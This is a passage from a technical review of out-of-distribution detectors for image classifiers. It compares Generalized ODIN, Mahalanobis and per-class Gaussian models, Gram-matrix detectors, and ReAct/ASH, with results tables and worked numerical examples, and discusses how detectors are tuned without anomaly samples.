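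g can also be seen as a temperature that the network computes for each picture, whereas ODIN uses one T for all pictures. DeConf-C needs g because cosines lie between −1 and 1. With 100 classes and no divisor, the top softmax probability can never exceed about 7%, so the loss stays high however well the network learns. Removing g from this classifier lowered its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from about 92% to 62%.

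### Results without anomaly samples

The main comparison uses DenseNets and tunes none of the detectors on anomalies. ODIN's temperature is fixed at 1000, the Mahalanobis detector weights all layers equally, and the new rule sets ε for both and for DeConf-C. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR.

| Training data | Anomalies | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
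| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 50.0 | 47.8 | 81.2 | 93.4 |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 47.4 | 51.9 | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| | LSUN (crop) | 51.8 | 63.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 |
| | LSUN (resize) | 56.3 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 97.6 |
| | iSUN | 52.3 | 57.2 | 90.6 | 97.5 |
| | SVHN | 40.5 | 48.7 | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 25.3 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 87.8 |
| | TinyImageNet (resize) | 22.3 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
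| | LSUN (crop) | 23.0 | 53.0 | 31.6 | 75.0 |
| | LSUN (resize) | 23.7 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 93.8 |
| | iSUN | 21.5 | 58.4 | 81.2 | 92.5 |
| | SVHN | 18.9 | 35.3 | 43.3 | 77.0 |

DeConf-C scores best in every row. The paper describes both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector as significantly better than the baseline. This is true on CIFAR-100 but doubtful for ODIN on CIFAR-10, where ODIN catches slightly more anomalies in most rows but has a lower AUROC than the baseline in five of the six.

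ODIN performs much worse on CIFAR-10 when it is tuned without OOD samples. Tuned on normal data only, it caught 59.2% of resized LSUN pictures, compared with 96.2% in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which tuned it on OOD samples and used the same kind of network. The Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped less on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its detection rate for house numbers fell from 82.5% to 43.3%. The networks were trained separately, so some of these differences may not come from tuning. With CIFAR-100, ODIN even caught more resized LSUN pictures when tuned on normal data only (64.0% against 41.2%), although tuning on the anomalies themselves should rarely give worse results.

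For the Mahalanobis detector on DenseNets, FGSM samples seem to be a better substitute for OOD pictures than the new rule. Lee and colleagues' FGSM-tuned version caught more anomalies in five of the six pairs that appear in both papers. FGSM samples can also be used to set the layer weights, which a rule based on normal scores leaves equal.

DeConf-C compares less well with other detectors on a ResNet-34. Hsu and colleagues write that the OOD-tuned Mahalanobis detector does slightly better there, but the difference is large at 95% TPR. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, DeConf-C detected 55.1% of house numbers and 76.8% of resized LSUN pictures, while Lee and colleagues reported 91.9% and 90.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. The FGSM-tuned version of that detector, like DeConf-C, used no OOD samples. DeConf-C did better than this version in all three shared comparisons on CIFAR-100 but worse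 in two of three on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues list Generalized ODIN among the methods tuned on test samples. The validation set used to choose ε also supplies the normal scores for the evaluation, so the method is tuned on the normal test images but not on the anomalies. The resulting bias is probably small, because ε is chosen from six candidates without using the detection rate.

### How much the step contributes

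The supplement to *Generalized ODIN* gives results for the DeConf classifiers on a ResNet-34 with and without the step. These are the average AUROCs over the same six collections of photographs:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, no step | CIFAR-10, with step | CIFAR-100, no step | CIFAR-100, with step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeConf-I | 98.0 | 98.3 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| DeConf-E | 97.7 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
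| DeConf-C | 97.3 | 97.1 | 92.5 | 95.0 |

The softmax baseline averages 89.8% on CIFAR-10 and 76.6% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, DeConf-C therefore gains about 16 points from the decomposition and 2.5 from the step. On CIFAR-10, the whole gain comes from the decomposition, and the step slightly lowers the result. Only for DeConf-I on CIFAR-100 does the step produce nearly half of the improvement. The step may matter more for the TNR at 95% TPR.

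The decomposition lowered classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 but barely changed it on CIFAR-10. On the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, DeConf-C classified 75.8% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary network. Strong dropout narrowed this difference to one point but also made DeConf-C a worse detector.

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can use only the ε rule, which gives mixed results on ordinary classifiers. Hsu and colleagues tested the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with and without preprocessing on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-34, and concluded that the rule is effective, with gains that depend on the score. ODIN with the rule averages 83.9% on that network, seven points above the baseline. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 it averages 79.8%, ten points below the baseline, and its AUROC for house numbers falls from 87.7% to 63.9%.

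The step is more likely to be the cause than the higher temperature ODIN also uses. When Tajwar and colleagues trained their own ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used T = 1000 with no step, ODIN's AUROC for house numbers was 95.7%, slightly above the baseline's 95.0%. When they searched for the best ε using OOD samples, they also got ε = 0 for this pair.

### New classes and new styles

Photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR pictures in both subject and appearance. Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet, a collection of larger images in 345 classes and several styles, to separate these differences. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from 173 classes. The anomalies were photographs from the other 172 classes, plus sketches, infographics and quick drawings from all 345. The table, from the conference version of *Generalized ODIN*, gives AUROCs, with ε set by the rule for every detector except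 the baseline.

| Anomalies | Classes | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | new | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches | known | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches | new | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics | known | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics | new | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick drawings | known | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
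| Quick drawings | new | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

New classes in a familiar style are the hardest to detect. On these photographs, ODIN and DeConf-C both do about five points worse than the plain softmax baseline, and no detector detects more than 15.4% of them at 95% TPR. The comparison doesn't include either method without the perturbation, so it can't show whether the perturbation causes the drop.

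A change of style makes detection much easier, even when the classes are known. Whether that is a success depends on what the developer wants. Zhang and colleagues would count a sketch of a known animal as in-distribution, because its label still applies. By their definition, a detector with a high AUROC on known classes in a new style tends to reject pictures it should accept.

The pattern was similar on their own benchmark. On ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Generalized ODIN did better than the softmax baseline on far-OOD pictures (92.3% AUROC against 90.1%) but worse on near-OOD pictures (77.3% against 83.3%). On the full ImageNet, it was level with the baseline on far-OOD pictures and five points behind on near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, it beat the baseline on both.

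### What the rule leaves in place

The rule sets ε once, before deployment, using normal pictures and no OOD samples. The detector must still compute a gradient and run a second forward pass for every picture after deployment.

Developers who retrain with the decomposed output could drop the perturbation and keep most of the benefit. *Simple and Effective Out of Distribution Detection via Cosine based Softmax Loss* (2023) also uses a cosine-based classifier, but it does no input preprocessing and has no settings to tune on anomalies. Its score combines the length of the feature vector with a Mahalanobis distance.

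The perturbation is harder to choose without retraining. The same rule helped ODIN on one ResNet-34 and hurt it on another, and normal scores alone are not enough to predict which will happen. Some researchers still prefer to tune with anomalies. *Image based Outlier Synthesis* (2026), for example, chooses ODIN's ε from seven values between 0.0014 and 0.0098 by testing them on a validation set of OOD images.

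## Detectors that read hidden layers and leave the input unchanged

A developer can avoid choosing ε by scoring the original picture. The softmax baseline and the plain Mahalanobis detector do this. Two other designs also score the original picture but extract more information from the hidden layers. One fits a more flexible probability distribution to the features, and the other records which features are active together. Unlike some other detectors, neither changes the activations inside the network.

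### A separate distribution for each class

In the Intel Labs paper *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues start from the Mahalanobis detector and drop its assumption that all classes share one covariance. To test the assumption, they trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two logits. The two classes formed clouds of clearly different shapes. They also point out that the theoretical argument for a shared covariance applies only to the last layer, which feeds the softmax.

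Their first model gives each class c its own Gaussian, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The score is the log-likelihood of the features f(x), which for n features is

log p(f(x) | c) = −½ [n log 2π + log det Σ_c + (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If all classes share a covariance, the other two terms are the same for every class and only the distance matters. If each class has its own covariance, the score must also include log det Σ_c, which measures how widely the class spreads.

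Suppose a layer has one feature, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 for dogs, and a mean of 20 and a variance of 0.25 for trucks. A shared variance would be the average of the two variances, 2.125. In this table, lower numbers mean "more normal".

| Picture | Feature | Nearest class | Squared distance, shared variance | Squared distance, own variance | Own variance plus log term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
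| Normal dog | 3 | dog | 4.24 | 2.25 | 3.64 |
| Unfamiliar | 21.5 | truck | 1.06 | 9.00 | 7.61 |

The shared variance makes the unfamiliar picture look more normal than the dog. Using separate variances corrects the order, because trucks vary so little that a feature 1.5 away from their mean is unusual.

The second model is a Gaussian mixture, which adds up several Gaussians for each class so that it can fit a curved or ring-shaped cloud of points. The number of Gaussians is chosen from the normal data using a standard statistical criterion that penalises complicated models.

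Both models need more data than a model with a shared covariance. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, so the covariance matrix for a layer with 512 features would have no inverse, and the formula needs one. Ahuja and colleagues therefore average neighbouring activations and then apply principal component analysis, keeping enough directions to retain 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions.

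### Results on images

The experiments score three layers separately and never combine them. The table gives AUROCs, first with a shared covariance and then with a separate covariance for each class. The shared version is the Mahalanobis detector without the gradient step or the layer ensemble.

| Network and training data | Anomalies | Last layer | Middle layer | Innermost layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
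| Small network, MNIST | Clothing | 92.1 → 91.8 | 75.3 → 93.5 | 89.0 → 97.5 |
| | Letters | 91.9 → 93.2 | 93.4 → 96.3 | 93.1 → 97.2 |
| | FGSM | 84.4 → 85.9 | 66.8 → 85.7 | 62.6 → 92.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.0 → 93.1 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 92.3 → 94.3 |
| | LSUN | 79.8 → 80.8 | 84.3 → 82.9 | 84.3 → 82.9 |
| | FGSM | 87.9 → 89.0 | 91.8 → 91.9 | 91.8 → 91.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 77.2 → 75.2 | 73.3 → 84.7 | 51.1 → 78.1 |
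| | LSUN | 64.8 → 69.9 | 95.4 → 95.2 | 74.8 → 78.2 |
| | FGSM | 83.6 → 86.4 | 90.3 → 92.5 | 80.5 → 88.0 |

(The two inner ResNet columns are identical, which may be a copying error in the paper.)

Separate covariances raised the AUROC on average by 1.5 points at the last layer, 6.0 at the middle one and 9.0 at the innermost one. This fits the argument that the shared covariance suits only the last layer, although two of the nine rows account for 70% of the innermost layer's gain. The Gaussian mixture did about as well as the separate Gaussians, and Ahuja and colleagues suspect that its extra parameters are hard to estimate from limited data.

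The choice of layer often matters more than the choice of distribution. With separate covariances, the DenseNet's AUROC for LSUN is 95.2% at the middle layer and 69.9% at the last one. The paper gives no rule for choosing a layer, so a developer may again need anomaly samples to pick one.

The FGSM rows show detection of an unknown attack, because the models were trained only on normal images. But good results on FGSM are weak evidence that the models would detect harder attacks such as CW or DeepFool.

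### Attacked videos and poisoned networks

Ahuja and colleagues also applied their models to a network that recognises human activities in video clips. The attack, called adversarial framing, adds a border four pixels wide to each frame. It lowered the network's accuracy from 84.1% to 63.1% when the attacker knew nothing about the network and to 4.2% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Separate Gaussians on the logits detected the stronger attack with an AUROC of 99.4%, compared with 83.2% for Gaussians with a shared covariance and 12.0% for the highest softmax probability. The 12.0% is another case of a score ranking inputs in the wrong order, because the network was more confident about attacked clips than about genuine ones. On the weaker attack, the separate Gaussians reached 90.8% and the highest softmax probability reached 72.7%. In the stronger test, the attacker knew the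 classifier but wasn't trying to evade the detector.

Three of the four researchers reused the method in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2019). In the attack they studied, someone adds pictures with a small pattern and a wrong label to the training set. The trained network then works normally unless a picture contains the pattern. Because the training set might be unavailable, they fitted the distributions to clean held-out pictures instead. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting pictures with the pattern was between 85.1% and 95.8%, depending on how much of the training set was poisoned, compared with 51.0% to 71.2% when using the ordinary network's confidence.

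### The argument about advance knowledge

Ahuja and colleagues fit their detector on normal data and use no gradient step, but they don't argue against input preprocessing. They describe ODIN by its temperature and the Mahalanobis detector by its distance, without mentioning the gradient step in either. They also don't discuss whether a developer knows the anomaly or the attack in advance. They say that detectors for already trained networks, including those two, avoid multiple forward passes, but ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector do so only without the gradient step.

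Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* that preprocessing limits practical use because it requires knowing "in advance, which data is ID and which is OOD", or which algorithm produced an adversarial input.

This objection overstates what the gradient step requires. ODIN applies the same step to every image, and only the usual way of choosing ε needs labelled samples. Zhao and colleagues' table of earlier work also lists the kernel-density and LID detectors as requiring preprocessing. Neither alters the input, though both need adversarial images for fitting. Generalized ODIN is listed under the same heading, but it alters the input and needs no anomalies. The objection is therefore about tuning, and removing the gradient step does not by itself answer it.

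For each class, their own detector draws a boundary around the normal features at an early layer and another around the logits, then averages the two scores. It leaves the input unchanged. They say it does not depend on any known OOD set, but they choose the early layer by testing each layer on a mixture of OOD images, much as Abdelzad and colleagues did.

Using both layers helps because they catch different anomalies. On a ResNet trained on SVHN, Abdelzad and colleagues' early-layer detector caught 4.5% of CW images at 95% TPR, and the two-layer version caught 54.5%. The kernel-density detector, fitted on FGSM, caught 83.2%. Across all attacks, Zhao and colleagues' detector had the best AUROC in about half the cases. It did much better on fooling images, which are meaningless patterns evolved until the network is at least 99.9% confident in a class. It caught at least 96.9% of these on every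 network, while the softmax baseline and ODIN caught none.

### Measuring what a subspace leaves out

Principal component analysis makes the Gaussian models workable, but it can also hide anomalies. Suppose normal pictures vary along the first of two features and are always close to zero on the second. The analysis keeps only the first. An unfamiliar picture with features (3, 4) is then reduced to 3, and if 3 is an ordinary value for a dog, the picture gets a high likelihood.

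Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, use the discarded part as a second score. They map the reduced feature back to the original space and measure its distance from the original:

reconstruction error = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖₂

Here f̂(x) is (3, 0), so the error is 4. A normal picture with features (3, 0.1) has an error of 0.1.

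In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, but 29 of them hold 99.5% of the variance of normal features, which leaves a lot of room for such errors. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the low-variance directions were more useful for detecting house numbers, so a score that measures only what lies outside the 29 should work well. At this layer it does, detecting house numbers with an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 95.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 93.4% for the softmax.

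At one of the earlier layers, by contrast, the reconstruction error has an AUROC of 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Ordinary principal component analysis can describe only flat subspaces, and Ndiour and colleagues argue that features deeper in the network lie on curved surfaces. Kernel principal component analysis, which allows for curvature, raises the AUROC at that layer to 92.4%.

Ndiour and colleagues tuned these methods' settings, such as the share of variance to keep and the kernel width, on TinyImageNet, which they did not use for testing. This is fairer than tuning on the test anomalies, but it still requires OOD samples. In most cases, fitting the detector on only a fifth of the normal training data lowered the AUROC by less than a point.

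### Which channels are active together

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) wanted a detector that needs no tuning on anomalies. They check whether the activity in the network's hidden layers fits the class it predicts. If the network classifies a picture as a dog, but its hidden layers respond differently than they did to every training picture it classified as a dog, the picture is probably unfamiliar.

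A convolutional layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. Write the channels of layer ℓ as the rows of a matrix F, with one column for each position. The Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

The Gram matrix entry for channels i and j is the sum of the products of their activations at each position. The entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Researchers had already used Gram matrices to describe the textures and style of a picture.

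Many weak activations can add up to an innocent-looking total and hide an anomaly. Sastry and Oore therefore also compute higher orders, which give more weight to strong activations:

Gᵖ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

The powers and the root apply to each number separately, and the root keeps the different orders on a similar scale. The detector uses every order p from 1 to 10 and stops there because larger powers risk numerical overflow.

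1. Before deployment, the developer runs every training picture through the network and groups the pictures by predicted class. For each class, layer, order and matrix entry, the developer stores the smallest and the largest value.
2. For a new picture, the detector takes the ranges of the class that the network predicts and measures how far each value v falls outside its range:
 - δ = 0 if min ≤ v ≤ max
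 - δ = (min − v) / |min| if v < min
 - δ = (v − max) / |max| if v > max
3. It adds up the deviations over all entries and orders to get one number for each layer, δ_ℓ(x).
4. It divides each layer's number by that layer's average over normal validation pictures, so that layers with many channels don't dominate, and adds up the results:

 Δ(x) = Σ_ℓ δ_ℓ(x) / E[δ_ℓ]

5. If Δ(x) is above the threshold τ, the detector raises the alarm. The threshold is the value that 95% of normal pictures stay below.

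Sastry and Oore call the first step "preprocessing", but it is unrelated to ODIN's input preprocessing. It happens once, uses only training images and doesn't change them.

### A layer with two channels

Suppose a layer has two channels with two positions each, and we use only orders 1 and 2. The network predicts "dog" for two pictures. The picture of a normal dog has activations (3, 1) in the first channel and (0.5, 2) in the second. The unfamiliar picture has (3, 1) and (2, 1).

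For the unfamiliar picture, the order-1 entry for the two channels together is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The order-2 entry is the square root of 3² × 2² + 1² × 1², or about 6.08. The ranges below are invented examples of the range of each entry across training pictures that the network classified as dogs.

| Entry | Order | Range for "dog" | Normal dog | Unfamiliar picture | Deviation of unfamiliar picture |
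|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 with itself | 1 | 5 to 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Channels 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 3.5 | 7 | (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75 |
| Channel 2 with itself | 1 | 4 to 8 | 4.25 | 5 | 0 |
| Channel 1 with itself | 2 | 4 to 10 | 9.06 | 9.06 | 0 |
| Channels 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 6.08 | (6.08 − 3)/3 = 1.03 |
| Channel 2 with itself | 2 | 3 to 7 | 4.01 | 4.12 | 0 |

The picture of a normal dog has a deviation of 0. In the unfamiliar picture, each channel is as active as in a picture of a normal dog, but both peak at the same position, which they rarely do for dogs. The unfamiliar picture's deviation for this layer is 1.78.

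If normal validation pictures average 0.2 at this layer, the normalised deviation is 8.9. A second layer with a deviation of 0.3 and a normal average of 0.6 would add 0.5, for a total of 9.4. Because each deviation is divided by the normal average, normal pictures average 1 per layer, or 2 in total, so a threshold of perhaps 4 would easily catch this picture.

### Results against detectors tuned on the test anomalies

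Sastry and Oore compared their Gram detector with ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on the trained networks that Lee and colleagues had released. They tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on samples from the same OOD dataset they tested on, but used no anomalies to set up the Gram detector. Each cell gives the TNR at 95% TPR for ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and the Gram detector, in that order. The last column uses SVHN as the anomalies for the CIFAR networks and CIFAR-10 for the SVHN networks.

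| Network and training data | iSUN | LSUN | TinyImageNet | SVHN or CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 73.2 / 97.8 / 99.3 | 82.1 / 98.8 / 99.6 | 67.9 / 97.1 / 98.7 | 70.3 / 87.8 / 97.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 45.2 / 89.9 / 94.8 | 23.2 / 90.9 / 96.6 | 36.1 / 90.9 / 94.8 | 62.7 / 91.9 / 80.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.2 / 95.3 / 99.0 | 96.2 / 97.2 / 99.5 | 92.4 / 95.0 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 90.8 / 96.1 |
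| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 37.4 / 87.0 / 95.9 | 41.2 / 91.4 / 97.2 | 42.6 / 86.6 / 95.7 | 70.6 / 82.5 / 89.3 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 79.1 / 99.7 / 99.4 | 77.3 / 99.9 / 99.6 | 82.0 / 99.9 / 99.3 | 79.8 / 98.4 / 85.8 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 82.2 / 99.9 / 99.4 | 81.1 / 99.9 / 99.5 | 84.1 / 99.9 / 99.1 | 71.7 / 96.8 / 80.4 |

By their count, the Gram detector is better than both rivals in 15 of the 24 combinations, on par in 6 and second in 3. In the six they call "on par", it is behind by less than a point. (Their 87.8% for the Mahalanobis detector on the CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers is below the 96.4% that Lee and colleagues reported, so the lead of ten points there may really be about one.)

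The three losses are larger, at 11 to 16 points. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector caught 80.8% of house numbers and the Mahalanobis detector 91.9%. But the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on house numbers, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment it caught only 41.9% of them when tuned on FGSM examples instead. A developer with no OOD samples would do better with the Gram detector on this pair. The choice of tuning data explains less of the other two losses, on the networks trained on SVHN, because the Mahalanobis detector stayed at 94% or above there even with FGSM tuning.

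Eighteen of the 24 combinations use the shrunken photographs that Zhang and colleagues exclude from their benchmark because they contain artifacts. The Gram detector wins three of the other six and loses three. It relies mostly on early layers, which may pick up the artifacts. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it detected 97.2% of shrunken LSUN pictures but 65.5% of cropped ones. The Mahalanobis detector's rate fell even further, to 42.1% on the cropped pictures. The artifacts may therefore inflate the detection rates without explaining the Gram detector's lead.

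Sastry and Oore also relied partly on anomalies to choose their design. They compared 12 versions on these same OOD collections and found the published one generally the most robust. Measuring deviations from the mean instead of from the range would have closed most of the gap in two of the three losses, raising detection from 85.5% to 94.9% on the SVHN ResNet and from 80.2% to 94.2% on the DenseNet. But it would have cut detection of house numbers on the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 81.4% to 33.9%. Without anomaly samples, a developer couldn't tell which version suits their network.

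### Anomalies that look like the training data

The 24 combinations leave out the hardest pairs, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse. Sastry and Oore report these separately and acknowledge that their detector does badly on them. The table gives AUROCs.

| Network and training data | Anomalies | Softmax baseline | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
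| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 67.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 58.5 | 72.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 64.2 |

The softmax baseline beats the Gram detector in every row, without reading a hidden layer. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal has similar textures to one of a familiar animal, so most of its Gram entries fall inside the stored ranges, and the detector ignores variation within a range. Adding the softmax score did not fix this. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination caught 28.3% of CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 25.7% for the Gram detector alone and 37.0% for the softmax alone.

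The same weakness showed up in medical data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested the Gram and Mahalanobis detectors on networks that classify skin lesions, lung sounds and the movements of people with Parkinson's disease. Both detectors caught at least 95% of inputs that plainly did not belong, such as faces given to the skin network. But the Gram detector caught only 25.9% of skin lesions from a different collection, and the Mahalanobis detector caught 10.1%. They caught 41.8% and 45.6%, respectively, of lung sounds from a different stethoscope.

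These misses matter because the networks are much less accurate on the shifted data. The skin network's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 74.0% on the other collection, and the lung network's from 78.5% to 2.1% on the other stethoscope. The detectors did better with the Parkinson's network, where both caught at least 98% of the simulated tremors from another dataset.

Park and colleagues kept the gradient step in the Mahalanobis detector and tuned its size, ε, on FGSM samples. The tuned value was 0 for two of the three networks, skin and Parkinson's, so the detector scored the original input for those two.

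### Inputs that are not continuous

ODIN changes an input by a small step in a direction given by the gradient, so the input must be able to change by small amounts. A pixel value can go from 0.500 to 0.501, but there is no valid input 0.001 of the way from one word to another, or between two values of a category such as blood type.

Sastry and Oore note that neither their Gram detector nor an earlier detector, which used the means and standard deviations of channel activations, perturbs the input. Both can in principle work wherever the network has hidden activations. Sastry and Oore tested only on images, but some of their networks were fully connected and so had no grid of positions. On one such network trained on MNIST, the Gram detector caught 98.6% of Japanese characters, compared with 47.7% for the softmax baseline. Park and colleagues' sound and motion data are continuous signals,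 so they extend the evidence beyond photographs but not to text.

### What these detectors still need

The Gaussian models and the Gram detector can run only if the developer can read the network's hidden layers. They cannot be used when a company offers the network only through a service that returns labels or probabilities.

The detector also has to store a minimum and a maximum for each entry in a layer's Gram matrix, for every order and class. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different entries, so ten orders and ten classes require about 26 million numbers. Sastry and Oore reduced this to 102,400 by using only the sum of each row, which changed the results by less than half a point. With 1,000 classes, the row sums would still require about 10 million numbers for each such layer.

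Both designs need normal data, and the Gram detector needs two separate sets. The training pictures set the ranges, so their own deviation is always 0, and the developer must use other normal pictures for the layer averages and the threshold. One odd training picture can also widen a range permanently. DEEL's *Gram method*, a documentation page for a detector library, replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, which become more accurate as the developer adds data. It reports better results on two small tests, but the developer must also choose the quantile.

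The normal data also determine whose inputs the detector rejects. Park and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion network trained only on people with pale skin. The detector could reject a good photograph from a user with darker skin.

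## Tuning a detector without examples of anomalies

A detector that never alters the input has no ε to choose, but tuning its other settings may still require anomaly samples. ReAct and ASH, two widely used detectors, score the original image and change the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. Each has one setting, which researchers commonly choose by trying values on a collection of anomalies. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, February 2026) examined how much the choice of collection matters and proposed a way to tune detectors without such a collection.

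### Clipping large activations and removing small ones

ReAct and ASH normally use the energy score, which combines all the logits fᵢ(x):

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

Unlike the softmax, the energy score depends on the size of the logits, so it can separate the first section's panda and car, which have the same softmax probability but energy scores of 5.07 and 1.07.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, observed that unfamiliar pictures often produce a few very large activations in the last hidden layer. These spikes can raise the logits and make the picture look normal. ReAct therefore caps every activation h at a value c before computing the logits:

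h̄ = min(h, c)

Suppose the dog logit is the sum of four activations, and the other logits are so low that the energy score nearly equals the dog logit.

| Picture | Activations | Score, no cap | Score, c = 1.0 | Score, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1, 0.2, 3.2, 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A cap of 1.0 removes the spike without changing the dog's activations. A cap of 0.3 also reduces the dog's activations, and the gap shrinks from 1.9 to 0.5.

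In practice the developer sets c at a percentile p of the activations that normal pictures produce. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report these average FPRs over four OOD collections:

| p | no cap | 99 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 58.4 | 44.6 | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 41.5 | 74.6 |

Capping can nearly halve the detector's error or increase it, depending on p. Sun and colleagues chose p = 90 by testing seven values on images of random Gaussian noise. That value was also the best of the seven on the real anomalies, so noise was a good enough tuning set in this case.

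ASH, short for activation shaping, instead sets the lowest p percent of each picture's activations to zero (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022, *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). One version, ASH-B, then spreads the original total evenly over the remaining activations. Another, ASH-S, multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the totals before and after the removal. With p = 50, activations of (4, 3, 2, 1) become (5, 5, 0, 0) under ASH-B and about (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0) under ASH-S.

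ASH needs no statistics from the training data, which Djurisic and colleagues count as an advantage over ReAct. But someone still has to choose p, and the best value depends on the dataset and the network. For ASH-B it was 65 on ImageNet, 95 on CIFAR-10 and 85 on CIFAR-100. On a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, ASH-B had an average FPR of 47.1% with p = 65, only slightly better than the plain energy score's 50.4%, and 30.4% with p = 90.

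### What researchers tune on now

The OpenOOD benchmark reserves some anomalies for tuning. Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 classes for the CIFAR networks, and 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, for the ImageNet networks. The software tries a range of settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC on these pictures. The tuning classes do not appear in the test, but other pictures from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O do, so the developer can tune on pictures from one of the sources of test anomalies, which is not possible for a deployed detector.

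Recent papers choose their settings in different ways. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tunes on a separate OOD set whose classes do not overlap with the test set's. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) evaluate their detector without assuming that an OOD validation set is available, although it still has a clipping threshold to choose. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) picks the best settings separately for each kind of image artefact. It also found that settings can change a study's conclusions. Red ink marks were usually easier to detect than purple or black ones, but under some settings they were not.

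### Rankings that change with the tuning set

Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different OOD collections from the benchmark and measured the FPR on each test collection, using a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. A detector's FPR varied with the tuning collection, enough to change how the detectors ranked. They plot this variation but don't list the rates.

Mondal and colleagues compared ways of tuning detectors without real anomalies, and in their results the ranking of detectors by AUROC changed with the tuning method. On CIFAR-100, averaged over six test collections, ASH came second of five detectors and PLF came last when they were tuned on noise images. When the same detectors were tuned with Mondal and colleagues' own method, PLF came second and ASH last. A comparison of two detectors may therefore reflect how well the tuning set suits each of them.

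In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues compared ODIN with a detector that scores a picture by its average distance to sampled training pictures. ODIN did better on 4 of 16 dataset pairs without out-of-distribution (OOD) samples for tuning, and on 8 with them. Liang and colleagues' view that the choice of tuning set hardly matters held for most of their CIFAR-10 experiments with ODIN, but it does not apply to detectors in general.

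### Using known classes as simulated anomalies

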